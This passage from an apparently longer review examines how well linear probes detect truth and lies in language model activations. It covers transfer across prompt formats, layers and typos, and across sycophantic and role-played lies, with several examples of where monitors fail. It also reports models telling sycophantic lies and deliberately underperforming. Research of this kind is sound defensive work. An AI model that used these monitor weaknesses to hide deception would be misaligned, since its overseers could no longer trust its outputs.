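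An instruction can also improve transfer if it is present when the probe is fitted. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-operation equations without an instruction transferred weakly to the three simplest city tasks, but it averaged 0.96 when fitted and tested with one. In the Gemma models, transfer improved most clearly from the counting tasks to the simple city tasks. The instruction may lead the model to form a more uniform judgement of correctness across equations and cities, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

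### Which part of the prompt causes the change

The instructed prompt differs from the bare statement in several ways. Poulis and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of these differences, comparing the truth direction from each altered prompt with the direction from bare statements.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
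| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Low, almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a truth question |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a truth question |

Changing the full stop to a colon explains very little. The word "Answer" matters much more. When the prompt includes it, the probe reads a point where the model is about to respond, and the direction changes even if the opening words are nonsense. Otherwise, the probe reads the end of the statement, where the direction hardly changes even though the model has just been asked whether the statement is correct.

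The paper's main text attributes the change to the instruction, but these controls indicate that much of the rotation comes from reading the model at a different point, and that a question about truth adds to it. The nonsense and reading prompts did not improve transfer between tasks the way truth questions did, so the question has its own effect, though this seems to appear mainly when the model is about to answer.

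These results are fairly encouraging for monitoring prompts where instructions precede a claim. They are less encouraging for any monitor that is trained on the full stop at the end of a sentence but then reads the last token of a prompt, whatever that token is.

### Counting

Some probes fail even when the prompt format stays the same. At layer 25, a probe fitted on the two-city counting task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, close to guessing, while a probe fitted on the five-city task itself reached 0.82. So at least some truth information was linearly readable in the longer lists, but the two-city probe missed most of it.

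The two-city task probably doesn't teach what it is meant to, because a model can confirm that exactly two of two cities are in France by checking each city, without counting. Probe results on this task resemble those for two facts joined by "and", which suggests that the model takes this shortcut. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that most of the drop in the probes' own accuracy came at three cities, where the shortcut stops working. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little difference.

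The truth direction also accounted for much less of the variation in activations in the harder task, 1.1% for five-city counting compared with 17.0% for simple city sentences. However, longer lists make longer sentences, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of counting from that of length. The team also did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions correctly, so it is unclear whether the ceiling of 0.82 is due to the probe or the model.

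A probe fitted on two-operation arithmetic equations showed similar limits, scoring below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Probe scores also dropped on harder factual tasks in all four models, with or without instructions. Users often ask about totals, comparisons and calculations, so this failure could matter as much in practice as any formatting problem.

### Moving from raw text to a chat

Sturgeon and colleagues obtained a much better result when they changed only the format. They trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, presented as raw text, then applied it unchanged to held-out statements from the same data inside the turn markers of each model's chat template. The AUROC was 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B at layer 24 and 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B at layer 56, compared with about 0.98 for a probe used in the same format as its training data.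 The format change therefore didn't worsen the ranking in Qwen and worsened it only a little in Llama, although the offset between formats would still have required a new threshold.

That success also depended on the layer. In layers 24 to 30 of the 80-layer Llama model, the same transfer fell to chance. Yet when the researchers fitted probes on all but one of the raw-text datasets and tested on the one left out, layer 30 averaged 0.852, the best result they list between layers 18 and 32. A developer who chose a layer this way could pick one where the probe stops working when the statement appears in a chat message. The failure at layer 30 also weakens the role-playing results that the paper reports at that layer, though not the main ones at layer 56.

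### Why the two results differ

The choice of layer explains more of the apparent conflict than model size does. Both studies found layers where a probe transfers and layers where it doesn't, and Sturgeon's team reported the headline figures from layers that worked. Part of the conflict therefore comes from comparing results across all layers with results at a chosen layer. Poulis and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, but size doesn't explain the conflict well, because probes in the chat experiment transferred better in the smaller of the two models.

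The most likely remaining cause is the token the probe is applied to. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's turn and applied the probe to its last token, which ended a sentence in both formats, with no added question or cue to answer. This is close to the control in which Poulis and colleagues dropped "Answer:" and the probe's direction barely changed. The training data also differed. Sturgeon and colleagues pooled four of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, while Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on one task.

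A third experiment supports the explanation based on position. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the statement. They used three conversational formats and two 8-billion-parameter models, and always tested on a topic that the probe had not seen. Probes fitted on bare statements transferred well to conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Neither fitting the probe on one of the short conversational formats nor using the TTPD classifier from *Truth is Universal* fixed this.

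Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the activation at the end of the false statement was the same in the short conversation and the one with small talk. The probe failed because it read the activation at the end of the conversation, where the model was processing other text.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried a different fix. They ended every conversation, in both training and testing, by asking the model in the same words whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly, though transfer among the short formats became slightly worse. As a control, they asked the model to count letters instead, which also helped with long conversations, but less. Ending every prompt in the same way therefore accounts for some of the gain, and asking about truth accounts for the rest.

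This can be reconciled with the finding that "Answer:" disrupts a probe if the disruption comes from a mismatch between the ending used in training and the ending in use. A monitor could either add the same closing question to every conversation, which takes extra computation, or apply the probe at the end of each claim as it appears. The second option requires finding the claims, which is easy in a one-sentence test but hard in a reply of a thousand tokens.

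To get these transfer figures, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation separately for every format and topic, which removes any constant shift before the probe is applied. They acknowledge that a monitor receiving a single conversation cannot do this without some other way to find the right average. Another limitation is that the false statements were simple ones written in advance, not lies the models produced on their own.

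Nobody has yet combined the changes in one experiment. Such an experiment would fit one probe on bare statements in a single model, then vary the chat markers, the added question and the reading position independently at every layer. It would need little compute on a model of 8 billion parameters. Without it, the explanation based on position rests on comparing studies that differ in several other ways. The chat experiment also doesn't show what happens when a statement appears among other requests, or after twenty earlier messages. Von Klinski and colleagues got a much weaker result with a bare-sentence probe on the same Llama 3.3 70B, which is a reason for caution, although their test used the model's own answers and so changed more than the format.

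### Information placed before the statement

Real prompts often contain information that bears on a claim, which makes it less obvious what a probe should output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises before statements and measured how the probe's output changed. In one example, the statement is that days in New York are shortest in December, and the premise is that December falls in the New York winter. The prompt may label that premise correct or incorrect.

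If the prompt denies the premise, a probe that tracks what follows from the prompt should give the claim a lower score, while the score from a probe that tracks what the model represents as true about the world should stay the same. Adding an irrelevant premise, or one whose letters have been replaced with random characters, should not change either probe's score.

Schouten and colleagues compared probes by dividing each unwanted change in probability by the change that a relevant premise produces. Suppose a probe gives the claim a probability of 0.6 on its own, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.7 after an irrelevant one. The error is |0.7 − 0.6| / |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.5, so the irrelevant premise changed the probability half as much as the relevant one.

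One study tested four ways of fitting a probe, including logistic regression and the difference of means, on two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7b. The statements came from school science questions and descriptions of pictures. The probes generally responded to premises, but premises that should have made no difference often also changed their outputs. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data.

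The researchers also shifted the activation of a premise along the truth direction and found signs that this changed the probe's score for the statement that followed. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws inferences, which is evidence that the probes read more than an accidental pattern. But a false claim early in a conversation could then alter the scores of later claims, which may be a problem for a developer who wants to catch falsehoods about the real world.

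In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) used longer contexts, whose average length ranged from about 50 to 660 words across datasets. For each statement, they prompted the model both to support it and to reject it, and took the difference between the activations for the true response and the false one. They measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the context, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

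The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers. The angle shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, but it never reached zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. Context also generally moved the true and false activations further apart, which by itself should make true and false statements easier to tell apart.

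This result agrees with the other evidence for avoiding early layers, but the study did not test one fixed probe in both conditions. Its vectors also contain the difference between preparing to write "Yes" and preparing to write "No", which is unrelated to the facts and could make the vectors look more alike than the underlying truth signals are.

### Averaging over several tokens

All the experiments above take one activation per prompt. Other probes average the activations across a reply, so the effect of changing the format can depend on which tokens are averaged. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 gives an example, though its labels mark deception rather than the truth of a fixed statement.

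The researcher fitted probes on 287 role-playing replies and tested them on 912 multiple-choice answers, including some in which a model had deliberately underperformed. The researcher then restated each answer in a fixed one-sentence template that gave only the chosen option. Both probes used activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one averaging them over the whole reply and the other over the last four tokens.

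| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised the whole-reply AUROC and lowered the last-four-token AUROC by almost as much. The researcher later found that, in some training examples, the code had started a new assistant message instead of continuing the existing one. Correcting this changed the results little. With the corrected code, the rewriting raised the whole-reply AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC from 0.570 to 0.376.

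Neither probe worked well on the template, since both still ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not. The template also removed the reasoning behind an answer's "deceptive" label, so it is doubtful that the label still applies to the remaining sentence. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B, the template had almost no effect on the whole-reply AUROC. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946, and nobody knows whether the probes relied on that information.

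## Experiments that refit the probe on altered text

When a probe fails on reworded text, the truth signal may have moved, or it may have become unreadable to any linear probe. Fitting a new probe on labelled examples of that text can show which happened. In Poulis and colleagues' counting task, for example, a refitted probe did much better than the old one on longer lists.

Transfer therefore tests one particular probe, while refitting tests whether any probe of that type could work. If the new probe succeeds, a developer can recover the signal with labels from the new text. If it fails, reweighting the old data will not help, because that still produces a linear probe on the same activations, which cannot do better than the best linear probe for the new text. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, λ is at least the error of that best probe. But a successful refit does not show that λ is small,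 because the old and new text may need different probes.

If a probe refitted on altered text fails, that is evidence only that the type of probe the researchers chose can't separate true from false statements at the layer and token they chose. Even that conclusion holds only if they had enough labeled examples to find the best probe.

### Ten models and five kinds of alteration

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted more than 2,000 probes to altered text. They used ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets. True-False is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple sentences. The other three consist of questions: MMLU covers school and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. They joined each question to one of its candidate answers to make something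 like a statement.

| Alteration | Method |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits |
| Punctuation noise | A stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Unusual word order | Clauses rearranged in the style of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character |
| Negation | Software negates the sentence, which reverses its label |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish |

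For each altered version, the team fitted and tested new linear and non-linear probes on the activation at the statement's last token. For comparison, they showed the model six examples, asked it whether each statement was correct, and used the probability of the answer "correct" as a score.

They then needed a common scale for how unfamiliar each version was to the model. Training data is rarely public, so they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

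perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log p(token *i* | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16. In OLMo, whose training data is public, versions of True-False with higher perplexity generally contained word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

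### How quickly the signal faded

All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on unaltered True-False sentences in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues measured the rate of each decline by the slope of a fitted line.

| Dataset | Linear probe, 8B | Asking the model, 8B | Linear probe, 70B | Asking the model, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
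| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

The non-linear probe had similar slopes in the 8B model, with −0.43 on True-False and −1.76 on MMLU. In the 70B model its slopes were −1.53 and −5.30. (These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one on True-False in the 8B model, but the difference is well within the margin of error.)

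It is unclear how large a drop in AUROC these slopes represent. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor equals the correlation and cannot go below −1. They would make more sense as percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. On that scale, a 10-point loss gives a slope of −0.5 if perplexity rises by 20, and −2 if it rises by 5. MMLU and the 70B model might then have steep slopes partly because the same typos raise their perplexity less.

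Comparing methods within one model and dataset avoids this problem, because the perplexities are the same. Asking the 8B model directly was generally no more robust than using the probe. With the 70B model, performance declined more slowly for direct questions than for the probe on all four datasets. If the 70B model had lost the facts, its answers should have worsened about as much as the probe's, so much of the probe's decline in that model probably has another cause.

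The choice of layers is one possible explanation. In every model but the smallest, the team tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth-from-last layer and the last layer. These cover the second half of an 8B Llama model with 32 layers well, but in the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they leave a gap from layer 28 to about layer 72. In a Llama model of the same size, Sturgeon and colleagues got good transfer to chats at layer 56, which falls in that gap, and chance performance in layers 24 to 30.

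The flattest slopes are those of the linear probe in Gemma 3 4B, which round to zero on every dataset. This could mean that the signal is robust, but a probe that starts out close to guessing also has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUROC on the original sentences was only 0.59.

### Correct answers, translation and negation

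The team repeated the MMLU analysis using only questions that the 8B model had answered correctly. The non-linear probe started with a higher AUROC on these questions, but its slope was steeper, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 on the full set. For asking the model, the slopes were −0.67 on these questions and −0.59 on the full set. The signal therefore still weakened with changes in wording, even on questions the model had answered correctly. But the model had answered the original questions, and it may not have answered the reworded versions correctly.

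Within MMLU, the slopes varied widely by subject. Sociology had a slope of −0.57 and world history −2.04, although the probe's starting AUROCs were similar, at 0.80 and 0.83. The history questions average 238 words, against 22 for sociology, and the probe's AUROC fell quickly on all three history subjects with very long questions. The probe was not reliably more robust on subjects with lower perplexity, so the researchers doubted that more training data alone would fix the problem.

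Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered the probes' AUROC more than such a small rise would predict. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that truth signals depend on resemblance to the training data, at least if perplexity measures that resemblance. However, perplexity is hard to compare across languages, because a model may split French words into more pieces than English ones, and the later pieces are often easy to predict.

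On negated True-False sentences, by contrast, the refitted probes did about as well as on the originals, which suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the old probe and not in the model's activations. But refitting shows only that some feature separates the labels in the new text. In the two-feature example from the theory section, a probe fitted only on negated sentences would take the direction (1, −3) and label all of them correctly, but get every affirmative sentence wrong. To show that a feature is a general truth signal, a probe would have to work on both kinds of sentence.

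### Is the knowledge itself brittle?

Haller and colleagues' experiments show that truth becomes harder to read from the last token as text gets noisier. The experiments are much weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the wording seen in training.

Some alterations can change a statement's meaning while its label stays the same. One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", and one wrong digit gives an element the wrong atomic number. If a share *e* of the labels in each class becomes wrong, even a probe that separates true from false statements perfectly has an expected AUROC of only 1 − *e*, or 0.90 with 10% wrong labels. Heavier noise can also make a rare name unrecognisable, and a human reader might then do no better than the probe.

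A symbol every five characters is also unlike anything most users type, and the researchers say they included such noise to make the text unfamiliar, not to imitate users. However, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites a finding that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammar errors.

Their own experiments show how much the choice of token can matter. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then added about three typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the typos were added and 85.4% after. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by roughly 50 degrees, but less than 15% of that effect remained about ten tokens later.

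| Probe | Caught without errors | Caught with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, last token of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Retrained on messages with errors, same token | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Retrained after a fixed ending of about 30 tokens, read at its end | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Retraining at the same token recovered about 70% of the loss, and moving the reading point recovered nearly all of it. Refitting at only one token can therefore overstate the damage to a signal. True-False sentences are especially prone to this because any typo in an eight-word sentence is close to the full stop. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly found that a truth probe improved markedly when they moved it from the statement's last token to the end-of-turn marker.

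The comparison is limited because malicious intent usually shows in many words of a message, whereas a typo in a city's name may stop the model from retrieving the one fact that matters. Probing a later token would not recover that fact. Combining tokens is not a complete solution either. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a small network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 percentage points, more than the single-token probe did.

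The amount of training data may also matter. Each fit uses about 5,000 sentences from True-False and passes over them only five times. An activation in the 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, so even the linear probe has more weights than training examples. Those sentences are enough when the text is clean, but noise scatters the activations, so the probe needs more examples to find the same direction. Plotting AUROC against the number of labelled sentences would show whether the noise removed the signal or only made it harder to learn.

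Large Llama models look better on a different measure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models the same questions with changes in phrasing, format, context and language. They removed the part of each activation's movement that all questions shared, then divided the size of the remaining movement by the typical distance between the activations for two different facts of the same kind. The stability score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is this ratio.

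On factual questions, the score rose from 0.427 in the smallest Llama 3 model, which corresponds to a movement of roughly 1.3 times the distance between facts, to 0.638 in the 70B model, or roughly 0.6 times that distance. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families, however, the largest model was less stable than the next largest. The researchers used the final quarter of each model's layers, most of which Haller's team skipped in the 70B model. The score does not measure whether true and false statements separate.

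Shi and colleagues also found that this instability matters for behaviour. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, it stayed correct under new kinds of change 83.8% of the time when the score was high and 66.3% when it was low. Some knowledge therefore seems less stable than a correct answer suggests, though this is not evidence of a general collapse. The result makes it harder to blame the errors in Haller's experiments on the probes alone.

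### Changing what counts as "not true"

Refitting also requires deciding how to label statements that are neither true nor false. The relabelling experiment by Dies and colleagues shows how much this decision can matter. Their statements were about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some involved invented things that could not have been in the model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom.

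The researchers moved one of these groups from the "not true" class into the "true" class, refitted the probe, and counted how many of its verdicts changed. In the first version of the study, which covered 16 models, moving the invented statements changed up to 4.8% of verdicts for cities, 12.2% for medicine and 40.6% for definitions. Moving the fictional statements changed at most 8.2% of verdicts.

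The positions of the activations help explain the difference. For cities, the activations for invented statements were on average 0.58 from those for true statements, not much further than false statements at 0.40, while fictional statements were 2.28 away. Changing the labels of points near the boundary will move almost any linear classifier, so a large shift alone is not a sign that the model represents facts poorly.

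The 40.6% figure should not carry much weight, because a revised version with 21 models found much smaller effects. Fewer than 8% of the probe's "true" verdicts changed in every domain, while asking the models directly gave far higher rates. The labelling decision still matters for real prompts, since users often mention private people, new products and small companies that are missing from a model's training data. A probe trained only on true and false templates will still score claims about them, but its training does not determine what that score should be.

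### Recall and truth

Refitting can fail even on clean text with a simple format. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may draw on that association both when it correctly says that he studied there and when it wrongly says that he was born there.

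They put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model, and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to later tokens and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. An unassociated error is closer to a guess that would have been much the same for another name.

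Cheang and colleagues then fitted separate probes for associated and unassociated errors, each with 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. In Llama-3-8B, probes on different internal signals had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors and only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. Because each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of error, a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain the gap.

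Fine-tuning the models by training small sets of added weights gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused to answer 82% of new questions of that kind. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33%. The simplicity of a linear probe therefore doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

The experiment is biased, however, because the researchers selected errors that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which removed one of the cues that would normally distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They found the same similarity when they altered activations at other points, which partly answers this objection. The probes also used activations from before the model wrote its answer, and the one on the last token used only the final layer. A probe placed after the answer, in a middle layer, might do better. The results support the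 claim about recall for predicting errors in short factual answers, but not for judging every statement a user might write.

They also give a reason to distrust high scores on templates. False template sentences usually pair a city with a country it has little to do with, so a probe that detects only familiar associations could label most of them correctly. In real use, people probably ask more often about well-known subjects, where associated errors are more common. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the people whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, and 29% on those with the most.

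## Experiments across kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Users ask about definitions, novels, moral questions and arithmetic, and a model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact, because the user wants to hear it, or because it was instructed to lie. Rewording a sentence about Paris doesn't test a probe on this variety, so researchers have trained probes on one kind of truth or lie and tested them on another. If a probe works on kinds missing from its training data, developers have some reason to trust it on prompts nobody anticipated.

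### Early results

In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2024, a researcher fitted about 1,500 probes to Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The researcher measured each probe's "recovered accuracy", which is its accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of a probe trained on that dataset. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a difference-of-means probe trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries, reached 92.8%.

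It is easy to score well on this measure. If the best probe reaches only 60% accuracy on a hard dataset with two options, random guessing gets 50%, which is 83% of the best probe's accuracy. On most of the datasets, a probe also only had to score the correct answer above the wrong answers to the same question, with no need for a threshold. A monitor that sees one answer at a time cannot make that comparison, so it needs a threshold.

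Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, showed that the variety of a probe's training data matters a great deal. They trained one set of probes only on TruthfulQA and another on 41 datasets from 14 tasks. They tested both on eight datasets from three tasks not in the training data: sentence completion, short factual answers and summarization.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model |
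|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus examples from the test datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

These are average accuracies in Llama-2-7b-chat, where guessing would give about 50%. The logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA had reached 82% on new TruthfulQA items, but it did little better than guessing on the other datasets. Training on a broader range of datasets recovered much of the lost accuracy. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

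Logistic regression gained ten points over broad training when it was trained on examples from the test datasets (last row of the table). Much of this gain came from summarization, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 64% to 90%. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false summaries, so the probe may have learned to recognize that model's style as well as falsehood. The probe's advantage over asking the model directly varied by model and was only about one point in Llama-2-13b-chat.

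### Two opposite results from 2025

A year later, two studies measured different things and reached opposite conclusions. Bao and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*) found that probes trained on simple statements generalize well to logical combinations and question answering. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025) concluded that models probably have several truth directions that no single probe can capture.

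| | *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simple statements on six topics | One question-answering or maths dataset at a time |
| Label | Mostly whether a supplied statement or answer is true | Whether the model's own answer is correct |
| Token | The last token of the text | The stop token after the answer, or the token before it |
| Layer | 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B | The last layer, or three quarters of the way through |
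| Standard of success | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC close to that of a probe trained on the target task |

Bao and colleagues first trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The AUROC was above 0.5 on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they used only one layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer can determine whether a probe tends to score false negated statements higher than true ones.

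The team then trained probes on all the simple statements and found an AUROC above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions, on questions about a supplied passage, and on summaries. Putting five worked examples before an exam question improved the results, and the improvement was almost the same when three of the five had wrong answers. The probe's output seemed to depend on whether the final answer was correct, with the earlier answers serving as context. On exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

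An AUROC above 0.5 is a very low bar, though. In one test, the team sampled Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions and kept those that the probe labelled true. Of all the sampled answers, 55% were right, compared with 64% of those kept. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Filtering with the probe would improve a set of answers, but a developer who used it to detect errors would miss most of them.

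Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets. The probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions but mostly failed to transfer to biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). The researchers overstated this result when they called the directions nearly orthogonal. In the 3,584-dimensional activations of their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, two random directions usually have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03, so a value of 0.3 would indicate a substantial shared component.

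They also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. These probes performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, and replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small networks did not help. The team also wanted a threshold that would let the probe accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct on a new task. The strictest method accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of correct ones.

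The conclusions conflict more than the results do, partly because the teams judge success differently. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 on a new task would count as a success for Bao's team, but as a failure for Azizian's if training on that task gave 0.85. The labels also differ, which could matter because a model that makes an arithmetic slip may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. The choice of layer may contribute too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues found that transfer between kinds of truth was best at intermediate layers, and Azizian's team did not test the middle layers.

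A probe can also transfer well because two datasets share something besides truth. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for lie probes in all six transfers between geography, science and history, but the lies followed the same template in every subject, so the probes may have detected that instead. One way to check for this is to train a classifier on the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this check to one of Marks and Tegmark's transfers, from city sentences and their negations to negated translation sentences. The word-based classifier scored 0.50, no better than guessing, so surface wording does not explain the original probes' accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in two Llama-2 models.

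### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues wrote *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to explain why some studies found a general truth direction and others did not. They built a dataset covering five kinds of truth, with about 1,200 statements for each of the first four in the table and 4,000 ethical examples.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
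| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the truth is not wrong. | Telling a jury the truth is wrong. |

The non-ethical statements appeared as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. For the ethical examples, the user described an action and the assistant judged it.

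A second dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its preferred answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice science and maths questions to find out which answers it preferred. They then asked again with a biography that presented the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. Suppose the model first chose A. Its second reply counts as a lie if it switches to D when the user favours D, and as honest if it repeats A when the user favours A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

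In the third dataset, mentioned earlier, a request to play a dishonest person comes before Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. Ying and colleagues call it expectation-inverted and count its true sentences as lies. The main results, for probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from that dataset | Above 0.95 |
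| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | High, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | The five kinds of truth | Low, such as 0.60 on definitional |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

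The expectation-inverted labels are debatable, since a developer who wants to catch falsehoods would label those sentences the other way round. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of 0.55 into 0.45, so probes trained on ordinary truth do badly under either definition. They do not simply track literal truth, because their AUROC under the original labels would then be near 0. The reverse transfer is more informative, because its AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72 when the sign of the score is flipped. The probe trained on these lies therefore did pick up some literal truth, but with the sign reversed.

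The sycophancy result is also hard to interpret because the model may not have been lying. If a supposed physics professor says the answer is D, the model might come to favour D. Llama-3.3-70B gave sycophantic answers to 8.5% of the questions, more often when it was less confident or had first answered incorrectly, which fits this explanation. To reduce the problem, the researchers kept only questions on which the model had been more than 50% confident. Keeping only those it had first answered correctly gave similar results, so persuasion is probably not the full explanation, but neither filter rules it out.

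A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected new ones very well, so the activations contain some usable signal. The signal may reflect a difference between the user's suggestion and the answer the model would have given, rather than the model representing its reply as false. That would explain why probes trained on simple facts miss it, though a developer could use the signal either way.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make sycophantic lies harder to detect with a general truth probe. In two Qwen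 models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly.

Joint training produced the most promising result. A single linear direction classified 85% of the logical claims correctly and did better on the other datasets, reaching 100% on replies about insider trading. In the theory section's terms, λ appears to be small for these datasets. But the joint probe had trained on other examples from every dataset in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect sycophantic lies without training on any. The researchers warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

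### A similarity measure that accounts for transfer

Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the differences in transfer with a modified cosine similarity. Let *a* be the weight vector of the probe they transfer and *b* that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ Σ *b* / √[(*a*ᵀ Σ *a*)(*b*ᵀ Σ *b*)].

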